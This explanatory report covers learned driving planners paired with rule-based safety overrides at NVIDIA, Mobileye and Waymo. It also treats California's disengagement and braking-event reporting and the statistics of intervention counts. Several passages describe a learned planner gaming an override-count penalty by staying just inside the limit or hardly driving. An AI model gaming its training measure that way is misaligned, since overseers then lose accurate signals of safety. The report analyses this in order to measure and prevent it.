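NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two complete driving systems in parallel. A network trained end to end does the core driving, and the other system is a conventionally engineered safety stack. NVIDIA says the safety stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. It may therefore catch errors that a check sharing the network's perception would miss. In the CLA, the software is a driver-assistance system, and a human is still responsible. NVIDIA uses the same pairing in the new S-Class, whose architecture it describes as ready for driving without human supervision.

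The best available indication of how often the car uses the conventional stack's path is a secondhand report. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president. The car picks the safer and more comfortable of the two paths, and Tariq said it usually picks the network's. "Usually" could mean 60% of the time or 99.9%. If comfort affects the choice, the car can also pick the conventional stack's path when the network's path has no safety problem.

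Mobileye gives its rule, RSS, more explicit authority. In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) called RSS foundational to its vehicle safety architecture, saying it keeps vehicles' decisions within boundaries that others can verify. Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* describes "independent, verifiable layers with authority over the AI".

Mobileye is also moving toward learned planning. Its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes training a driving policy through self-play, with simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads. The simulator can generate billions of hours of driving overnight. In a job notice, *Reinforcement Learning Researcher (CTO Team)*, the company seeks someone to help build a learned planner of a kind that it says nobody has deployed at this scale.

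Of the three companies, Mobileye has the setup closest to the filter experiments, because it combines a published rule with a policy that learns in simulation. Mobileye doesn't disclose whether RSS is active during that training. If it is, and the reward favors progress, the policy could settle at the RSS distance or leave the braking to the safety layer. If it isn't, the policy first encounters the RSS limit in later tests or on the road.

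### Planners built on vision-language models

A vision-language model reasons about images in words, which helps with scenes that no driving rule covers. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own, so their output guides a faster system. The validation layer then checks that system's trajectories.

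Mobileye divides the work similarly. Its vision-language model gives guidance but outputs no trajectories, and the fast system and its formal safety layers handle safety-critical control. The guidance might make the car more conservative, discourage overtaking or favor yielding, according to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

NVIDIA gives the language-based model a more central role. Ali Kani, its head of automotive, told Turing Post that DRIVE AV pairs Alpamayo, its learned side, with conventional guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Alpamayo 1, the version released to researchers, has 10 billion parameters and outputs an explanation of its reasoning as it interprets video. The software in production cars may differ.

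When the language model only advises the planner, a falling intervention rate is harder to interpret. An update that makes the advice more cautious could reduce interventions by keeping the car out of dangerous situations, even if the planner's weights haven't changed. Wrong advice can also lead the planner to produce a bad trajectory. The override checks only the trajectory, so engineers who retrain the planner on that case may be correcting the wrong component.

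The table summarizes what the developers disclose about their overrides. Only the two research projects include enough detail to show how the override was incorporated into training.

| System | Active in training? | How often it acts | Use of logged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | no | 7.9% of driving time | engineers diagnosed failures in simulation |
| DriveIRL | a safety check selects the training targets | not reported | not reported |
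| Waymo | not disclosed | not disclosed | flagged driving becomes training data |
| NVIDIA | not disclosed | the network's path "usually" wins | road data feeds simulation; nothing specific to overrides |
| Mobileye | not disclosed | not disclosed | reproducible failures become training data; no mention of RSS interventions |

### Adaptation through retraining

A planner can adapt to an override that was never part of its training. Suppose a fallback keeps intervening because the planner takes corners too tightly. The cars log the planner's proposal, the correction and the surrounding scene. Engineers work out what the planner should have done, add this case and similar ones to the training data, and retrain. The next release takes fewer corners too tightly and triggers the fallback less often. After several rounds, the fallback's rules have influenced how the planner drives, even if every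 training run used only imitation learning.

Waymo describes a similar cycle, in which its Critic flags poor driving by the robotaxi fleet. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those situations, trains the planner on them, and tests the result in simulation before releasing it. Waymo doesn't say whether it uses corrections by the validation layer, though they would be obvious cases to flag. The Critic also evaluates comfort and smoothness, so it can catch bad driving that never triggers the layer.

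A rare intervention has little influence in ordinary training, because it makes up a tiny share of the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, propose giving such failures much more weight:

$$\min_\theta \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here *s* is a type of scene that someone can describe in words, *G*(*s*) generates variations of it, and ℓ is the error of the model *f* with weights θ. Training lowers the average error on the worst type of scene. If engineers raise a type's share of the training examples from 0.01% to 5%, it counts 500 times as much.

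Averaging within each type matters because a single failure may be a fluke or a labeling mistake. Mobileye's software, Meteor, therefore proposes a cause for a failure, searches for similar scenes and checks whether the model does unusually badly on them too. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) explains that when there are too few real examples, a simulator called Genario produces synthetic ones. The paper's examples are mostly perception failures, such as failing to detect partly hidden pedestrians or debris on the road. Fixing these could reduce interventions without teaching the planner anything about RSS, since a car that detects an obstacle earlier has more time to respond.

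Retraining on interventions does not guarantee that the planner will learn to keep a margin above the layer's minimum. For example, a planner might tend to follow at 40 m when driving at 20 m/s, while the layer requires 43.2 m. Engineers could train it on the layer's corrected trajectory, but that would teach it to drive at the limit. They could use a human's trajectory, but if that human followed at 30 m, retraining would make the problem worse. A target with a 50 m gap would leave some room for error.

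Retraining only on interventions also pushes the planner toward the limit. A car that follows at 43.3 m never triggers the layer, so its drive is never collected, however little room it leaves. Each round of retraining corrects the drives that cross the limit and ignores those just inside it. If managers also approve releases partly because interventions have fallen, engineers have a reason to favor changes that reduce interventions, much as a takeover penalty trains a planner to avoid them. An overly passive planner would also score well on that measure. Reviewing close following and needless slowing along with the interventions would counteract both tendencies.

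Fleet data can have a similar effect even if nobody selects the interventions. Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage, and the logs record the actions the cars executed, including any corrections by the safety layer. A planner that imitates those logs might learn to brake by itself where the layer used to brake for it, which would reduce its reliance on the layer, but it would also copy how late the layer braked.

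Developers could measure this slow adaptation by running each release's planner through the same simulated scenes twice, once with the override off and once with a fixed version of it on. Fewer crashes with the override off would show that the planner itself had improved, and the gaps would show whether it had moved closer to the limit. Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye give no such figures in their accounts. Public disengagement reports can't replace them, because a car usually keeps driving after an onboard layer corrects it.

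## Intervention and disengagement counts from vehicle fleets

Outsiders can't switch off a robotaxi's override layer to see what its planner would do, so they mostly rely on counts of interventions and disengagements. The best-known counts come from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which from 2014 required companies testing automated vehicles to report all their disengagements annually. Those reports ended in 2026, but most published analyses use them.

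### What the disengagement reports counted

The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For driverless cars, it meant a deactivation required for the safety of the occupants or the public. Corrections by an onboard rule layer don't count, so disengagement reports would omit the 7.9% of driving time that SafetyNet's fallback controlled.

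Companies had to judge when safe operation "required" a takeover. If a driver took the wheel near a school as a precaution, one company might report it and another might not. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement more broadly than the old rule's own text, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which analyzes the reports, cites criticism that the regulation's wording made the data less clear and less useful.

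The reports also left out a lot of driving. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* put the previous year's total at just over 4 million. Neither figure includes simulation, driving on private roads or in other states, or driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles for 2025. It drove 61.5 million miles in total between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so most of its driving was probably outside the reports.

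The California DMV warns that its disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people still use them that way. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, contrasted Nuro's 157,561 miles with the much higher mileages of Waymo and Zoox, and noted that Nuro's disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025. In 2025, Nuro averaged one disengagement every 646 miles. That rate depends on Nuro's routes, safety drivers and reporting policy as well as its planner. The rise in disengagements means little without the mileage for both years.

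### What researchers found in the reports

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites two studies in which cumulative disengagements rose with cumulative mileage, which is almost inevitable because running totals never fall. Another study it cites found that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones. The review presents this as a sign of how much test drivers trusted the cars, but a simpler explanation is that companies drove more in some months than others.

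Rates per mile are more informative than raw counts. According to a survey cited in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, automatic disengagements became less frequent as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The paper attributes the high manual rate to a lack of trust. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that drivers can also come to trust a car and intervene less, even though the system hasn't changed. Companies can also change the threshold at which the car disengages automatically. The lowest rate any company achieved in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. Trust and thresholds may account for some unknown part of that low rate.

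The reports also give little information about causes. The DMV set no standard categories, so each study devised its own. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the public data can't identify the underlying failure, although a company's own logs could. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) treats disengagements as events that recur over time, using data from a period when 34 manufacturers reported them. This tracks improvement better than a single average does, but the rate could still fall just because the route was easier.

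The evidence that disengagements predict crashes is weak. An early study described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* found a strong correlation between autonomous miles and accidents, but we would expect that if more driving simply leads to more crashes. Another analysis used reports from 2017 to 2021 to examine disengagements shortly before crashes, and linked them to human error, system failures, other vehicles and problems with the road. Because it starts from crashes, it can't show how many similar disengagements ended harmlessly. Neither study shows that companies with more disengagements per mile later have more crashes per mile, which would be needed to treat disengagements as a useful predictor.

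A disengagement helped cause a crash in October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to a federal investigation described by the California State Assembly, a diagnostic check could wrongly flag a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The check was supposed to make the car safer, and its false alarm would count as one more disengagement.

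### The rules since April 2026

The California DMV formally proposed new rules in April 2025. Its December 2025 revision dropped the annual disengagement reports, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. After one more round of changes in early 2026, the DMV adopted the rules on April 28, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

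Industry commenters had argued that disengagements have a weaker link to safety than other measures, because drivers often disengage for routine reasons or at their own discretion. The California DMV agreed. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the old reports with three kinds of event:

| Report | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
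| Immobilization | a driverless car stops in a travel lane and needs someone to retrieve or drive it |
| Braking event | the car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher |

Companies must also report mileage and crashes. They must report system failures and immobilizations under both testing and deployment permits, but braking events only under testing permits. A California DMV (2026) memo to manufacturers set August 26 as the start of monthly reporting and September 30 as the deadline for the first quarterly report, so researchers have had little time to analyze the new data.

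The new reports may contain less about learned planners than the old ones. If a planner in working order proposes to turn across oncoming traffic and the test driver takes over, it isn't clear that the event counts as a "malfunction". The old definition would have covered it because safe operation required the takeover.

Braking events are the closest of the three to a record of overrides. Each report gives the type of object that triggered the braking, the distance to it, the closing speed, the total loss of speed and the strongest braking averaged over half a second. An analyst could calculate the time to collision from the distance and closing speed, but not the RSS distance, because the report doesn't include the car's own speed.

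However, many overrides would go unreported. An RSS layer that brakes at exactly 4 m/s², as in the base case, stays below the threshold, while an emergency stop at 8 m/s² exceeds it almost at once. A company that replaced the emergency stop with gentler corrections could therefore report far fewer braking events without changing its planner. The DMV chose a narrow definition because it didn't want the public to mistake appropriate braking for a safety problem.

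Hard braking is plausibly connected to crashes. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators looked into inappropriate hard braking by Cruise's robotaxis after several rear-end crashes, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. But hard braking also prevents crashes, so a braking count can't simply replace a crash count.

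### Overrides, takeovers and remote assistance

Fleet statistics can fail to separate overrides by the rule layer, takeovers by the safety driver and remote assistance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information, advice or a new goal. The California DMV distinguishes this person from a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time.

Overrides are the most relevant to how a planner adapts, because they compare its proposals with a fixed rule. Takeovers and remote assistance also depend on human judgment and company policy. All three counts can change while the planner stays exactly the same:

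| What changes | Overrides | Takeovers | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the route includes more construction zones | more | more | more |
| safety drivers become more cautious | fewer, because drivers act before the layer does | more | little change |
| the envelope becomes stricter | more | fewer, if the layer acts before drivers get worried | more, if the car stops and can't continue |
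| the definition becomes narrower | fewer, if tiny corrections no longer count | fewer, if precautionary takeovers no longer count | fewer, if only remote driving counts |

Changing the envelope can greatly change the number of overrides. For example, if a planner follows at 40 m when both cars travel at 20 m/s, raising the guaranteed braking in the base case from 4 to 6 m/s² eliminates its overrides.

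The number of overrides also depends on what counts as one override. In the chattering example, the layer braked once every half second, which is 120 overrides a minute. An engineer could just as reasonably count the whole minute as one override, since the same conflict between the planner and the layer lasted throughout.

Removing the safety driver reduces takeovers to zero, no matter how the planner drives. The company then has to look at immobilizations and remote assistance, which are also affected by factors other than the planner. In 2023, for example, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

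### How much a low count can prove

Suppose a car drives *n* miles, and interventions occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile. The probability of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a car drives 10,000 miles without an intervention, the 95% upper confidence bound on its intervention rate is about one per 3,300 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 miles is too short a distance to establish that. A car with the best disengagement rate of 2019, one every 13,000 miles, would have about a 47% chance of completing 10,000 miles without any. It would have to drive about 39,000 miles without a disengagement to demonstrate that rate with the same confidence.

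Small counts are also hard to compare. Ten interventions in 10,000 miles are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one every 540 miles to one every 2,090. If a new release then has five over the same distance, the drop may be due to chance. Even if the rate had not changed, the 15 interventions would split at least this favorably for the new release about 15% of the time. Each new release also starts with no mileage of its own, and engineers can count earlier miles only if they assume that it drives like the previous release.

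The most doubtful assumption is that interventions are independent. On December 20, 2025, a power outage in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Most of those stops had the same cause, so they are not 1,593 separate pieces of evidence. Clustering also weakens what can be concluded from a record with no interventions. If every underlying problem causes five interventions, 10,000 miles without an intervention still limit the rate of problems to about one per 3,300 miles, but the limit on the rate of interventions rises to about one per 670 miles.

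### Two planners with ten overrides each

A count gives every override equal weight, even if it is large and reliable. In an invented example, two cars approach stationary queues at 20 m/s. In each car, the override layer steps in when 38.3 m remains and brakes at 6 m/s², which stops the car 5 m short of the queue. This happens ten times in 10,000 miles for each planner.

| Invented example | Planner A | Planner B |
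|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Proposed braking | 5.5 m/s² | none for another second, then 8 m/s² |
| Executed braking | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Correction at the start | 0.5 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Simulated outcome without the override | stops 2 m short | hits the queue at 10 m/s |

Suppose two planners' cars drive identically under the override layer, but planner A is slightly less careful than the layer, while planner B would have had ten serious crashes without it. California's braking reports would be the same for both. Because the planners differ only in the actions they propose, companies should log each proposed action next to the executed one. This should add little computation, since the layer has to compute both anyway.

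The size of the correction is a good first filter, but it can mislead. The layer might brake at 6 m/s² for a drifting plastic bag that the planner had rightly ignored. A correction of 0.5 m/s² might prevent a crash if the car stopped with only 1 m to spare.

Replaying the event without the override helps with both cases. Engineers reconstruct the scene in a simulator, switch off the override layer just before it stepped in, and let the planner keep driving and making new decisions. If its first proposal were held fixed instead, planner B would hit the queue at 20 m/s rather than 10. The replay's accuracy depends on the reconstruction. If the car's sensors missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian will probably be missing from the replay too, and simulated drivers may brake more helpfully than real ones.

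Companies should therefore use replays to add to the record, not to decide which events belong in it. Otherwise, a company whose simulator underestimates risk could leave out its worst events. The California DMV requires companies to report system failures regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened.

Companies should also log the time to the boundary, which is how long the car would take to cross the safety limit if it kept following its current proposal. Unlike the correction size, this can be measured even when there is no override. Suppose two cars follow a leader at 20 m/s, and both begin to accelerate at 1 m/s². With a gap of 43.3 m, the first car crosses the base-case limit after about 0.02 seconds. With a gap of 50 m, the second takes about one second. Both may have an override count of zero until they cross, but the second car's planner has much more time to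 change its proposal.

### When the count becomes a training cost

Intervention and disengagement counts are most useful when training doesn't depend on them. If training penalizes each override, the planner can lower the count by moving its proposals just inside the limit that triggers one, as Goodhart's law suggests.

Here is another invented case. A planner follows at 20 m/s, its gap varies according to a normal distribution, and the layer's own effect on the gap is left out. Engineers retrain it in two different ways:

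| Invented example | Original planner | Retrained, hugs the limit | Retrained, keeps its margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 50 m | 44.5 m | 50 m |
| Standard deviation | 5 m | 0.5 m | 3 m |
| Time below the 43.2 m limit | 8.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Time below 45.9 m | 21% | 99.7% | 9% |

The last row uses the distance the car would need if the leader could brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8. The planner that stays close to the limit is overridden the least often of the three. But if the leader can brake at 9 m/s², that planner follows too closely almost all the time.

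But engineers can also watch the margins. If overrides fall and margins stay the same, they have good evidence that the planner has improved. The last column supports this, since the planner there would also be safer if the lead vehicle could brake harder. This seems right to me for following distance, and it is a strong reason to keep counting overrides.

The margins have to come from the same set of scenes before and after retraining, or an easier route could explain the improvement. Progress has to stay about the same too, because a planner can avoid overrides by hardly driving, as HACO's stationary car did. If a sensor overestimates gaps, both the override count and the measured margins will look better than they should, so at least some of the measurements should come from an independent source, such as a roadside camera.

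Even if engineers add the margin to the training reward, the planner may make up the lost time elsewhere, for example by changing lanes more aggressively. Engineers therefore also need some measurements that the planner never trains on and that managers don't use to choose which release to ship.

UL 4600, a safety standard for automated products first published in 2020, describes a sensible way to use such measurements. Under the standard, developers define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, and link them to claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the linked claim may be false and the developer has to investigate. California now requires companies to describe their safety case, but its DMV doesn't prescribe a particular standard.

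A developer might claim that fewer than one override in 1,000 prevents a crash. The developer can't test this claim by counting overrides, but can test it by replaying them with the override turned off. The developer would need about 3,000 independent overrides, all replayed without a crash, to support the claim with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for clean miles.
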